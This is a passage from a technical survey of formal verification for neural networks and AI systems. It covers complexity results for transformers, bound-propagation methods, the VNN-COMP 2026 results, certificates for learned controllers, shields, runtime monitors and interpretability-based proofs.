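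Real hardware stores each number in a fixed number of bits, which makes the question decidable. With limited precision, a transformer cannot tell all very long texts apart. Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange show that if its position labels repeat periodically, pieces can be cut from any very long text it accepts and it will still accept what remains. A checker then needs to consider only texts up to a certain length, but that length can be exponential in the size of the network. For transformers with fixed-width arithmetic and arbitrary position labels, they prove that the problem is NEXPTIME-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem whose solutions can be checked in exponential time. Such problems can be far harder than NP-complete ones.

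Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025), in *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*, obtain an even higher complexity, EXPSPACE-completeness, for a simplified transformer in which each position attends to exactly one other. They construct transformers whose size grows only polynomially with a number n, but whose shortest accepted text has at least 2^(2ⁿ) symbols. For n = 10, that is more than 10³⁰⁸ symbols, so testing every text of practical length would wrongly suggest that the network accepts nothing.

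A deployed model normally has a maximum input length, which rules out such enormous texts. If the maximum is a modest number of tokens, the problem is in NP, like the one for ReLU networks. Even then, with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible texts of 1,000 tokens. Bergsträßer and colleagues say that verification tools for feed-forward networks have made substantial progress, but that transformers remain "largely out of reach".

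### Memory and tools

A language model produces one token, adds it to its input and runs again. *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (Jiang, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) proves that softmax transformers can carry out any computation this way if they can write unlimited intermediate steps. The construction uses the growing text as memory by counting the symbols in it. Each run of the network stops, but the loop may run forever, so Rice's theorem applies to it.

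Tools can have the same effect even if the model has a maximum input length. A Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, consists of a finite table of rules and an unlimited tape. A network that repeatedly reads and writes files can serve as the table, with the files as the tape. It can also write and run new programs, so a proof about the network has to cover every program it might write.

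No real agent has unlimited storage, so *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) considers finite systems. It reports that verifying safety over all finite systems at once is undecidable, while verifying it for one fixed finite system is decidable but PSPACE-hard. PSPACE-hard means at least as hard as every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. Adding memory and tools to a finite agent makes exact verification require more computation, but it remains possible in principle.

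### Programs built to be checked

These theorems rule out a checker that is right about every program, but they don't prevent anyone from proving that a particular program is safe. A developer needs a proof only for the programs that will run, and can choose programs that are easy to check.

Pérez-Acle states this as a theorem about admission lists. The checker must admit some programs and reject others. It can do both if there is a list that contains every program it must admit and none that it must reject, and a machine can decide whether any given program is on the list. The list may include or omit other safe programs. If the checker must admit every safe program, no such list exists.

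Engineers already use such lists. The Linux eBPF verifier admits only extension programs that it can prove safe. In proof-carrying code, each program comes with a proof of its safety, so the checker does not have to find one. Hasan likewise recommends attaching a proof to each output of an AI system.

However, the checker also rejects some safe programs. Pérez-Acle measured this for all machines of a simple type with three to five internal states. A list that admitted only machines without the forbidden operation never admitted an unsafe one, but the share of safe machines it admitted fell from 71.9% with three states to 47.3% with five. More sophisticated lists could admit more safe machines.

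*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) proposes restricting AI to systems that provably halt. Developers would build these systems from components with proven properties, combining them in ways that preserve those properties. A counter could stop an agent after a fixed number of steps, or the agent's objective could include a time penalty that eventually outweighs any reward. If the system always halts, a judge program can inspect each output and replace any unacceptable one with a harmless default.

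Melo and colleagues argue that guaranteed halting makes other properties decidable, including alignment. This is true if there are finitely many possible inputs, because a checker can run the system on each of them, but it is false in general. Pérez-Acle describes a program that receives a number n, works on a puzzle for n steps, and outputs 1 if it has found a solution and 0 otherwise. The program always halts, but it outputs 0 on every input only if the puzzle has no solution.

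Melo and colleagues acknowledge that a decidable question may still be intractable, and that a system that halts may still be misaligned. They see defining the judge program as the main practical difficulty. A judge that checks one output at a time could approve every step of a harmful plan.

Alfonseca and colleagues reject formal verification for superintelligence, arguing that it works only for highly restricted programs and inputs, whereas a superintelligent machine would use a language that can express any computation and would take the state of the world as its input. But a program that can carry out any computation can still be provably safe in a particular respect. For example, an interpreter that can run any code will never open a safe if it has no instruction for opening it and no other access to it.

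This works because opening the safe is a single operation that a designer can leave out or block. An agent could harm people through the same messages, purchases and code changes that make it useful, so a proof that it won't would also need a model of what those actions do in the world. Trained networks add another difficulty, because training usually selects them for performance and not for being easy to verify.

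## How is a single decision of a neural network verified?

Verifiers have proved properties of particular trained networks, even though verification is hard in the worst case. Most of these proofs concern a single decision, in which the network receives one input and computes one output. Proving that a long series of decisions stays safe is a separate and harder problem.

Marzari and colleagues define the single-decision problem with a set X of inputs and a set Y of unacceptable outputs. The network f violates the property if f(x) is in Y for some x in X. A verifier tries to find such an x or prove that none exists.

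### A network small enough to check by hand

Suppose a network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1, and computes

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)
h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)
y = h₁ − h₂.

The property to prove is that y is never negative.

The fastest method is interval bound propagation, which calculates a lower and upper bound for each unit in turn. Here x₁ + x₂ lies between 0 and 2, so h₁ does too. Similarly, x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, so h₂ lies between 0 and 1. The output y therefore lies between 0 − 1 = −1 and 2 − 0 = 2. These bounds are correct but too loose to prove the property. They are loose because the method treats h₁ and h₂ as independent, although both depend on the same inputs. For example, y cannot be −1, because that would require both h₁ = 0, which needs x₁ = 0, and h₂ = 1, which needs x₁ = 1. The calculation takes only about twice as much computation as running the network.

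Linear relaxation keeps some of that information by bounding each unit with a linear formula in the inputs. CROWN is a widely used method of this kind. Since x₁ + x₂ is never negative, h₁ is exactly x₁ + x₂. The other unit can be on or off, but over the range from −1 to 1 its graph lies below a straight line, which gives h₂ ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2. Therefore

y ≥ x₁ + x₂ − (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 = x₁/2 + 3x₂/2 − 1/2 ≥ −1/2.

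This halves the error but still does not prove the property.

Branch and bound divides the problem into cases and bounds each one separately. If h₂ is off, then y = x₁ + x₂. If h₂ is on, then y = (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₂. Neither expression can be negative, so the property holds. A verifier can also divide the input region, but that works badly here. With interval bounds, dividing the square of inputs into 10,000 smaller squares proves only that y ≥ −0.01, and no finite number of squares proves that y ≥ 0.

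A verifier that keeps splitting until every unit is fixed as on or off is complete, but each undetermined unit can double the number of cases. Units such as h₁, which stay on or stay off throughout the region, need no splitting. The difficulty of a query therefore depends heavily on how many units can switch within the region, as well as on the network's size.

Solver-based methods give the whole problem to a general-purpose solver. For a mixed-integer solver, one writes z for x₁ − x₂ and adds a variable a that must be 0 or 1:

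h₂ ≥ 0, h₂ ≥ z, h₂ ≤ a, h₂ ≤ z + 1 − a.

If a is 0, these constraints force h₂ to be 0, and if a is 1, they force h₂ to equal z. The solver then finds that the smallest possible y is 0. If a could take any value between 0 and 1, the constraints would allow h₂ to be as large as (z + 1)/2, which is the line that CROWN uses. The answer is exact because a must be a whole number, but this requirement also makes large problems slow to solve. Other solvers reason about logical constraints, and when a combination of on and off units leads to a contradiction, they record it and skip other cases that contain it.

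Modern tools combine these methods, typically searching for a counterexample first, then trying bounds that are quick to compute, and splitting only if those fail. Memory is another limit, because standard implementations of bound propagation keep all the weights and the coefficients of the linear bounds on one graphics processor. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) adapts techniques from the training of large models to divide the weights and coefficients among several processors.

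Developers can also change the network instead of the verifier. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) discusses a theorem that for any robust network, there is a very similar one that interval bounds can prove robust. However, constructing it probably takes exponentially many units. In practice, they train networks to be easier to verify, which usually makes the networks less accurate.

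### The 2026 verification competition

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) has compared verifiers every year since 2020. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues describe the latest round in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026). Thirteen tools ran on cloud computers of equal cost, and the main track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 queries in total. A tool earned 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, earned nothing if it ran out of time, and lost 150 points for an incorrect answer. The organisers then rescaled the points so that the best tool on each benchmark scored 100.

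| Place | Tool | Main method | Score | Queries solved | Incorrect answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | Linear relaxation, branch and bound | 2,344 | 3,164 | 1 |
| 2 | Vibecheck | Several kinds of bounds, branch and bound, mixed-integer solver | 2,279 | 3,108 | 0 |
| 3 | PyRAT | Zonotopes, branch and bound | 1,814 | 2,679 | 0 |
| 4 | NeuralSAT | Logical solver with bounds | 1,726 | 2,637 | 94 |
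| 5 | NNV | Star sets | 1,150 | 1,991 | 0 |
| 9 | SuperSimple | Linear relaxation without branching | 665 | 1,551 | 14 |

Zonotopes and star sets are geometric shapes that enclose all the values a layer can produce and, unlike intervals, record how those values vary together. α,β-CROWN had also won the previous year, as Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025). Vibecheck is new, and its developers created it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code.

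SuperSimple is a deliberately basic tool that searches for a counterexample and then tries linear relaxation once, without branching. Its results give an idea of what branching adds. On ACAS Xu, a set of networks that advise aircraft how to avoid collisions, it proved 54 properties, while the leading tools proved all 139 that were true. But on a malware-detection benchmark it solved 149 of 150 queries, so branching was hardly needed.

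The results of α,β-CROWN on eight of the benchmarks show how much the difficulty varies.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Proved | Counterexample found | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (aircraft collision avoidance) | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| safeNLP (classifying sentences) | 4,000 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| VGG-16 (photographs) | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| TinyImageNet (small photographs) | 3.6 million | 139 | 38 | 23 |
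| CIFAR-100 (small photographs) | 2.5–3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Vision transformers (small photographs) | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Networks trained for certification (small photographs) | not listed | 27 | 11 | 22 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.7 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |

### What the size of a verified network means

The largest network in the table was the only image classifier with no unresolved queries, while 77 of the 200 queries on the much smaller transformers remained unresolved. Parameter count is therefore a poor measure of what verifiers can handle.

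VGG-16 takes an image described by 150,528 numbers. The 18 queries about it range from changing one of these numbers to changing all of them slightly. If the change is small enough, most units stay in the same state, so the verifier may have few separate cases to check even in a huge network. Such a proof covers only images very close to one photograph.

The vision transformers have only two or three layers and three attention heads, and they classify about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. Their designers replaced a standard component, layer normalisation, with one that is easier to verify. Each colour value in the image may change by at most 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary image file. The benchmark excludes images that a simple method can verify, so the success rate on all images would be higher.

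The benchmark also excludes almost all images for which an attack could find a counterexample, so a tool that always answered "proved" would do very well. The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 queries, 77 more than α,β-CROWN. Ladner and colleagues include a warning that this benchmark may not reveal unsound verifiers, and ACT gave ten incorrect answers on other benchmarks. The competition therefore does not establish that ACT's 200 proofs are correct, though they may be.

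Training for verifiability helps, but making a network more robust still tends to lower its accuracy. One network in the competition correctly classifies 83.5% of the test images in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. For 66.0% of the images, α,β-CROWN could also prove that no change of up to 2/255 per colour value alters the correct answer. For a network trained to withstand changes of up to 8/255, the two figures fall to 57.2% and 35.5%. Across six such networks, 5% of 60,000 queries remained unresolved after 1,000 seconds each.

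### Attempts on language models

Language models are transformers, whose attention layers multiply pairs of numbers that both depend on the input. The earlier example has no such multiplication. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) explains how to bound these products. Suppose q and k both lie between 0 and 1. Then qk ≤ q and qk ≤ k. Either bound alone can be loose. If q is 1 and k is 0, the first allows a product of 1 when the true product is 0. The smaller of the two bounds is better, but it is not linear, and tracking both at every multiplication would make the number of combinations grow exponentially.

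Their solution uses the fact that the smaller of q and k equals

q − max(0, q − k).

The second term is a ReLU, so verifiers can apply the relaxations they already have for ReLU networks. In 1,400 tests on ten models that classify the sentiment of text, this gave tighter bounds than the previous best method for most tasks, though it was somewhat slower. Liu and colleagues nevertheless describe transformer verification as "at a very early stage". *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification* (Huang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) instead tightens the bounds by interpolating between earlier ones, and verifies many queries that previous methods could not.

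Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, analysed GPT-2 small, a language model with 124 million parameters. A language model represents each token as a list of numbers, called its embedding. They asked whether the model's most likely next token stays the same under any change of up to 0.002 to each number in the input embeddings. Their method certified this for 45 of 50 texts when it compared only the 20 most likely tokens, and for 20 of 50 when it compared the whole vocabulary.

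These perturbations are too small to change any words. Zhang and colleagues calculate that changes of 0.001 to 0.002 are only 3–7% of the distance to the nearest other token. The certificates are also not full proofs, because the method approximates the network by a linear function, and Zhang and colleagues bound the error by estimating it from samples and doubling the estimate. They can prove a bound instead, but on a small synthetic transformer the proved bound was at least 75 times larger than the sampled estimate. An extensive search for counterexamples found none, which is good evidence that the estimates are adequate, but samples can miss the worst case.

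*BlockCert* (2025) analyzes TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, by measuring how well a simplified version of each block reproduces the original. A computer-checked theorem then combines the blocks' errors into a bound for the whole model. The theorem is general, but the errors are measured on recorded inputs, and the paper states that it gives no formal guarantee for all possible inputs.

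A verifier can handle much larger models if it considers only one prompt. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) bounds the probability that a model's response to a given prompt passes an automatic check. It builds a tree of possible responses, always extending the most probable unfinished one. Suppose the finished responses that pass have a total probability of 0.6, those that fail have 0.1, and the remaining 0.3 is unexplored. The probability of passing is then between 0.6 and 0.9. The bounds hold whenever the search stops, and they tighten as it continues.

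Wadhwa and colleagues applied this to five models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, checking for leaks of private data, insecure code and toxic language. They call a prompt risky if the probability that a response passes the check is below a chosen threshold. Their verifier identified up to 7.6 times as many risky prompts as a sampling method with the same budget. However, the number of possible responses grows exponentially with their length, so a large share of the probability can remain unexplored. A bound for one prompt also does not apply to other prompts, even slightly different ones. Wadhwa and colleagues base their claims about many prompts on a sample, so those claims are statistical.

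### Real numbers and computer arithmetic

Most verification algorithms treat a network as a function of real numbers, but computers round the result of almost every operation. In the common 32-bit floating-point format, 16,777,216 + 1 rounds to 16,777,216, so (16,777,216 + 1) − 16,777,216 gives 0, while (16,777,216 − 16,777,216) + 1 gives 1. Two programs that add the same numbers in a different order can therefore produce different outputs from the same network. A property that holds by a very small margin in real arithmetic can fail on an actual computer.

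Earlier rounds of the competition accepted a counterexample if it broke the property to within a small tolerance. This effectively enlarged the set of allowed inputs, so one tool could correctly prove a property while another produced an accepted counterexample to it.

In 2026, the organisers required the input of every counterexample to lie exactly within the allowed region. They then ran the network on that input with a fixed version of a standard program. If the output broke the property without any tolerance, the counterexample was valid and any tool that had claimed a proof lost points. If the output only came within 0.0001 of breaking it, the tool that found the counterexample still earned full points, but tools that had claimed a proof lost no points. Ladner and colleagues call the rule a compromise, because the standard program also rounds its results and another program might produce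 a different outcome.

A verifier can allow for rounding in its own calculations, as PyRAT does on ordinary processors. A developer can also require a margin larger than any possible rounding error in the running network. Neither precaution protects against bugs in the verifier's code. One benchmark contains counterexamples that standard attacks rarely find, and even α,β-CROWN gave its one incorrect answer there. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network, but a tool that returns "proved" does not have to supply a certificate, though the organisers hope to require one eventually.

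### Choosing what to prove

The usual specification for an image classifier is local robustness. For an image x and a distance ε, it requires that

if |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every i, then x′ receives the same label as x.

This robustness property is easy to state and check for any network, but it is only a substitute for what people want. A network that labels every image "cat" is perfectly robust, but it mislabels every image of anything else. Even a correct and robust classifier may fail if the camera tilts slightly, because tilting can change many pixels by more than ε.

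ACAS Xu allows more meaningful specifications because its five inputs describe the positions and movements of two aircraft. Engineers can express a situation such as "the other aircraft is far away and much slower" as ranges of these numbers and state which advice is unacceptable. Few inputs are this easy to interpret, so one benchmark describes realistic distortions of handwritten digits with a second neural network that generates slanted versions of an image. A proof then covers the distortions that this second network can generate, which may differ from those that occur in use.

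The safeNLP benchmark has a similar difficulty with language. One of its two classifiers should recognise when a user asks whether they are talking to a robot. The benchmark generates rewordings of a question, uses a language model to turn each one into 30 numbers, and draws the smallest box around the results. The verifier checks that the classifier gives the right answer everywhere in the box. Another rewording could fall outside the box, and the box may contain points that match no sentence. The proof also does not cover the language model that produces the numbers.

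A requirement that an AI system never propose a harmful plan is harder still. The same command to delete old backups might be routine maintenance or sabotage, depending on what else is stored and who needs it, so no range of output values separates the two. Wadhwa and colleagues acknowledge that harmfulness has no complete formal specification, and their guarantees are relative to whichever automatic check the user chooses. If that check is a trained classifier, a model could pass verification and still produce harmful plans that the classifier fails to recognise.

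## What can be proved about a learned controller over an unlimited time?

A self-driving car can crash even if a verifier has proved that its network always brakes fully when a wall is within 10 metres. If the car is travelling at 20 metres per second and braking slows it by 5 metres per second every second, it needs 40 metres to stop. The failure happened earlier, when the network let the car reach a state from which no action could prevent a crash.

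Checks on single decisions miss such failures, so a proof that the car never crashes has to cover the network together with a model of how the car moves. Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026), in *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems*, use the term neural feedback system for this combination. At each step the network π reads the state x and picks an action, and the dynamics f give the next state:

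x_{t+1} = f(x_t, π(x_t)).

### Following every possible run

Reachability analysis starts from a set of initial states and computes a set that contains every state the system could be in after one step, then after two, and so on. If none of the sets up to step T contains an unsafe state, the system is safe for T steps. At each step, *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) uses bound propagation to find the range of actions the network could choose anywhere in the current set, then applies the dynamics to those states and actions to get the next set. The analysis can also run backwards, by finding every state that might lead to an unsafe one and checking that no initial state is among them. Akinwande and colleagues combine the two directions.

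Computing the exact sets is intractable for nonlinear systems under neural control, as *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (2025) notes, so tools enclose them in larger sets with simpler shapes. The excess can grow at every step. Suppose the state is a pair of numbers, and each step rotates it by 45 degrees around the origin. A square of possible states stays the same size as it rotates. But if a tool encloses the rotated square in an upright box, the box is 1.41 times as wide as the square. The next step rotates and encloses that box, which multiplies the width by 1.41 again. After 20 steps the box is 1,024 times as wide as the true set, and it may well contain unsafe states that the system can never reach.

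A tool can reduce this growth by treating several steps as one large function or by using more flexible shapes, but both require more computation. *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) describes exact sets whose complexity grows with the number of units that could be on or off. That number depends on the size of the network, the size of the initial set and the number of steps, so the paper also gives a method that caps the complexity but produces looser sets.

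A finite analysis occasionally covers unlimited time. If the set for some step lies entirely inside the set for an earlier step, the system can never leave the sets that the tool has already computed. Sets that keep growing, like the boxes above, never meet this condition.

### Checking temporal-logic specifications

Some requirements involve more than avoiding a set of states. Linear temporal logic expresses them with operators such as □ ("always") and ◇ ("eventually"). Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, give the example of an office robot that must visit two offices again and again, never enter the conference room while it is busy, and visit the break room at least once:

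□◇O₁ ∧ □◇O₂ ∧ □(C_busy ⇒ ¬C) ∧ ◇B.

Here □◇O₁ means that at every moment, a visit to the first office still lies ahead.

A model checker translates the formula into an automaton, a small machine that reads the run and tracks progress. The automaton for the two offices has three states and returns to its starting state each time the robot completes a round of both. The robot therefore meets the requirement if the automaton returns to that state infinitely often. In a building with 100 locations, there are at most 300 combinations of location and automaton state. A run that violates the requirement must eventually stop returning to the starting state, and since there are finitely many combinations, it must then repeat one. The checker only has to search for a reachable loop that avoids the starting state. If there is none, the requirement holds for all time, even though it is a liveness property.

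Probabilistic model checkers such as PRISM and Storm calculate how likely a random system is to meet such a requirement. Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Provable guarantees for data-driven policy synthesis*, points out that these tools are limited to state-based models. Most physical systems have continuous states, and rounding ten measurements to 100 values each produces 10²⁰ states. According to Marzari and colleagues, combining the system with the automaton can increase the number of states exponentially.

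### Barrier and Lyapunov functions

The main route to unlimited time is a certificate that makes it unnecessary to follow the runs at all. For safety, the certificate is a barrier function, which assigns a number B(x) to each state such that

- B(x) ≤ 0 for every initial state;
- B(x) > 0 for every unsafe state; and
- if B(x) ≤ 0, then B(f(x, π(x))) ≤ 0.

The condition B(x) ≤ 0 is then an invariant, so the system never reaches an unsafe state.

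For the car, let v be its speed and d its distance from the wall. Its stopping distance is v²/10, so a suitable barrier function is

B = v²/10 − d.

While the car brakes fully, the stopping distance and the remaining distance shrink by the same amount, so B stays constant. A policy therefore never hits the wall if it brakes fully whenever waiting one more step would make B positive. This one-step proof applies to every step of an endless drive.

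A Lyapunov function proves that a system settles down. It is zero at a target state, positive everywhere else, and lower after every step. For a drone that should hover in place, it might combine the drone's speed with its distance from the right position. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, show how to check this condition with the tool that won the 2026 verification competition. They join the policy, the dynamics and the Lyapunov function V into one large function,

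V(f(x, π(x))) − V(x),

and the tool tries to prove that it is negative throughout a region, apart from a small tolerance to deal with the target itself. A claim about unlimited time thus becomes a query of the same kind as a claim about one decision. A further argument must show that the system stays inside the region.

### A bound on the probability of ever failing

Wind, friction and sensor noise make most real systems random, and a barrier that no gust could ever push the system across may not exist. The probabilistic counterpart is a supermartingale certificate. It is a function V that is never negative, is at least 1 on every unsafe state, and satisfies

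E[V(x_{t+1}) | x_t] ≤ V(x_t),

which means that its expected value never rises. The probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is then at most V(x₀), the value at the start. If V(x₀) is 0.001, the system has at most a 0.1% chance of becoming unsafe in all future time.

This follows from Ville's inequality, which *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) states in a slightly different form. If we freeze V when it first reaches 1, its expected value after each step is still at most V(x₀). That expected value is also at least the probability that V has reached 1, because V is at least 1 in those runs and never negative in the others. So that probability is at most V(x₀) for any number of steps. In the same way, a gambler who starts with $1 in a fair casino and cannot borrow has at most a 1-in-1,000 chance of ever holding $1,000, however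 long she plays.

Consider a robot near a cliff that moves one step away from the edge with probability 2/3 and one step towards it with probability 1/3. At a distance of x steps, let V = (1/2)ˣ. At the edge V is 1, and its expected value after one more move is

(2/3)(1/2)ˣ⁺¹ + (1/3)(1/2)ˣ⁻¹ = (1/2)ˣ,

exactly what it was before. A robot that starts ten steps from the edge therefore has at most a 1-in-1,024 chance of ever falling.

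This bound does not grow with the number of steps, as the chance of failure would if the risk per step were constant, because the robot tends to move away from the cliff and its risk per step shrinks. If a wall stopped it 20 steps from the edge, it would always have some small chance of 20 unlucky moves in a row, so it would eventually fall with certainty and no certificate could give a bound below 1. Useful bounds for unlimited time exist only when the total risk over all future steps is small, for instance because the task ends or because disturbances are too weak to push the system out of some safe region.

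For other systems, the proof can allow the expected value of V to rise by up to c per step. The chance of failure within T steps is then at most V(x₀) + cT, a bound that grows with the horizon and can become very loose. With V(x₀) = 0.001 and c = 10⁻⁹, the bound for a million steps is 0.2%. *Stochastic Barrier Certificates in the Presence of Dynamic Obstacles* (2026) found that a single certificate for all steps gave weak bounds over long horizons, while certificates that change with time gave much tighter ones.

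Similar certificates can prove liveness. If V must also fall by at least some fixed amount per step on average until the system reaches its goal, the system must eventually reach it, because V would otherwise become negative. In *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates*, Abate, Contro and colleagues (2026) study certificates that can prove a system meets a requirement with probability 1, for any requirement written in linear temporal logic. They prove that, with suitable rewards, a policy's value function contains such a certificate if the policy meets the requirement and makes progress within a bounded expected time. The value function is the expected future reward from each state, which reinforcement learning already estimates. The experiments cover only small grid worlds with finitely many states.

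### Training a certificate and checking it

Nobody can write a certificate by hand for most neural policies, so researchers train a second network to serve as the certificate. Badings, Koops and colleagues (2024) do this in *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates* by alternating between a learner and a verifier. The learner trains the certificate on sampled states, with a loss that penalises violations of the certificate's conditions. The verifier then divides the state space into small cells and checks each condition at the centre of each cell, with enough margin to cover how much the functions could change within the cell. If a condition holds at the centre but without enough margin, the verifier divides the cell further. If it fails at the centre, the learner receives that state as a new training example. The learner may also adjust the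 policy, so the final proof can apply to a slightly different policy from the original.

Training can use any shortcut, because the guarantee depends only on the final check. That check is hard when the required probability is high. To prove 99.9999% safety, V has to rise by a factor of a million between the initial and the unsafe states, and a function that steep has to be checked on tiny cells. Badings and colleagues instead train the network to output the logarithm of V, which only has to rise by about 14. The method certifies the probability that the system reaches its goal without ever entering an unsafe state. In their tests, the policy and the certificate each had three hidden layers of 128 neurons.

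Proofs can cover much larger systems if the systems have a special structure. In *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity*, Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour (2026) study monotone systems, in which raising any part of the state or input never lowers any part of the next state. In their traffic model, more cars on one stretch of road never lead to fewer cars on another. They also require that any state above an unsafe one is unsafe. The worst state in a cell is then its top corner, so checking a few corners covers the whole cell.

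| System | Study | State dimension | Proved probability | Average run time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four tasks, including a pendulum and collision avoidance | Badings and colleagues | 2 | 99.9999% | 42–175 seconds |
| Triple integrator (a simple linear system) | Badings and colleagues | 3 | 99.9999% | 454 seconds |
| Robot moving in a plane | Badings and colleagues | 3 | 99.99% | 400 seconds |
| Motorway traffic | Alavi and colleagues | 1,000 | Certain | 542 seconds |
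| Oscillators connected like a power grid | Alavi and colleagues | 13,659 | Certain | 787 seconds |

With four state dimensions, Badings and colleagues proved up to 99.99% within 90 minutes, but only in five of ten attempts. Dividing each dimension into 100 parts gives 10,000 cells in two dimensions and 100 million in four. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) also attributes earlier work's restriction to low dimensions to this partitioning. On a standard model of interacting species, Alavi and colleagues compared their method with two that do not exploit monotonicity. Those two worked in two dimensions but did not finish within 12 hours in three. The new method took about ten seconds in 100 dimensions. In the traffic example, however, the only network is the certificate, so there is no learned controller to verify. Few robots are monotone, since steering further left moves a robot away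 from one obstacle and towards another. Any system can be embedded in a larger monotone one, but the resulting bounds may be loose.

The certificate can be a small neural network. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026) uses networks with five to ten neurons per layer and reports that the size needed depends more on how complicated the dynamics are than on the number of dimensions. Its loss function covers whole sets of states instead of samples, so a certificate is valid as soon as training converges.

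### Shields

A shield enforces safety at run time, so nobody has to verify the policy. When the policy proposes an action, the shield checks whether the next state would still be in a set of states from which the system can remain safe. If not, the shield substitutes an action that keeps the system in the set. In the car example, the shield lets any network drive until one more step without braking would make B positive, and then it brakes. Because the proof covers only the shield and the dynamics, the network can be any size and can keep learning.

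A shield works only if every state in the safe set has at least one action that keeps the system in the set whatever the disturbance, and the shield can find that action in time. Marzari and colleagues report that shields with guarantees have mostly worked in small, discrete settings. Kwiatkowska describes a more realistic case, a robot that plans its path among pedestrians. A trained model predicts where people will walk, a statistical method estimates how wrong the predictions might be, and the planner builds a new shield as it goes. The guarantee holds with a chosen probability and depends on the error estimate.

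### When the assumptions fail

All these proofs need dynamics that are known or at least bounded. Giacobbe and colleagues give the example of a robot that moves 0.01 units towards a target with probability 3/4 and slips back by the same distance with probability 1/4. Its distance from the target falls by 0.005 per step on average, so the distance itself is a certificate that it will arrive. The real route might include a slope that the model leaves out. If the robot slips 35% of the time there, the distance still falls by 0.003 per step on average, and a certificate with a weaker requirement would still work. If it slips 60% of the time, the distance rises on average and the proof fails. An invalid certificate only leaves the property unproved, and in this example the robot would still arrive eventually.

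Designers can allow for such errors by requiring the condition to hold for a range of dynamics, such as every slipping rate up to 40%. A wider range makes a certificate harder to find, and a motor that wears out may eventually fall outside any fixed range. A guarantee "for all time" therefore holds only while the real system stays within the model.

A monitor can sometimes detect that a certificate no longer holds. Giacobbe and colleagues built one that places imaginary bets that V will fall more slowly than the certificate requires, and raises an alarm if it ever multiplies its stake by 20. While the certificate is valid, these bets cannot make money on average, so by Ville's inequality the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%. In a simulated building that lost 12% of its heating, the best of three versions raised an alarm in all 50 runs, after a median of 732 observations.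 When another controller's actions were 5% too weak, no version detected this in more than 19 of 50 runs, even though the certificate's condition failed at every step. The absence of an alarm is therefore weak evidence that the certificate still holds, and an alarm may come after the damage is done.

The unsafe states must also be definable as a region of the state space. If the designer lists collisions but forgets that the car must not block an ambulance, the proof is still correct but doesn't rule out blocking one. The policies that Badings and colleagues verified receive the exact state. A policy that relies on a camera may act on a wrong estimate of the state, and the proof would have to bound that error too. For agents in open-ended environments, even writing down the state is an unsolved problem.

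Finally, the policy must stay fixed, because the certificate's conditions depend on the policy's weights. After an update, the old certificate may still be valid, but someone has to run the verifier again to find out. If the policy keeps learning during use, its weights become part of the state. This would raise the state dimension from 2 to more than 33,000 for a policy of the size in these experiments. Proofs for such agents therefore usually have to rely on a shield or on the learning-theory bounds for agents that ask for help.

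## Can understanding a network's internals make proofs about it shorter?

None of the proofs about trained networks described so far uses an explanation of how the network reaches its answers. A verifier pushes bounds through the layers in the same way whether the network has learned a simple rule or memorised a table. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to find the algorithm that a network's weights implement, for example by working out which units detect curves in an image and how later units combine them. If researchers know that a network follows a simple rule, a proof based on that rule might cover millions of inputs at once.

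Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, developed this idea into a method. They write a verifier program that reads a network's weights and calculates a lower bound on its accuracy. They also prove, once and on paper, that the program's answer is valid for any weights. In the version that Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) use in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, the verifier V takes both the weights θ and an explanation E, and must satisfy

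V(θ, E) ≤ accuracy(θ) for every θ and every E.

A wrong explanation can therefore make the bound weak but never false.

A good proof gives a lower bound close to the network's true accuracy and takes little computation to verify. Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by the amount of this computation, because a record of it makes up most of the proof. They don't count the time people spend studying the network. Running the network on every possible input gives the exact accuracy but takes the most computation, while a bound of 0% takes none. A verifier can also run the network on half the inputs and prove a bound of up to 50% without understanding how the network works. An explanation of the network is useful if it gives a better bound than this method for the same amount of computation.

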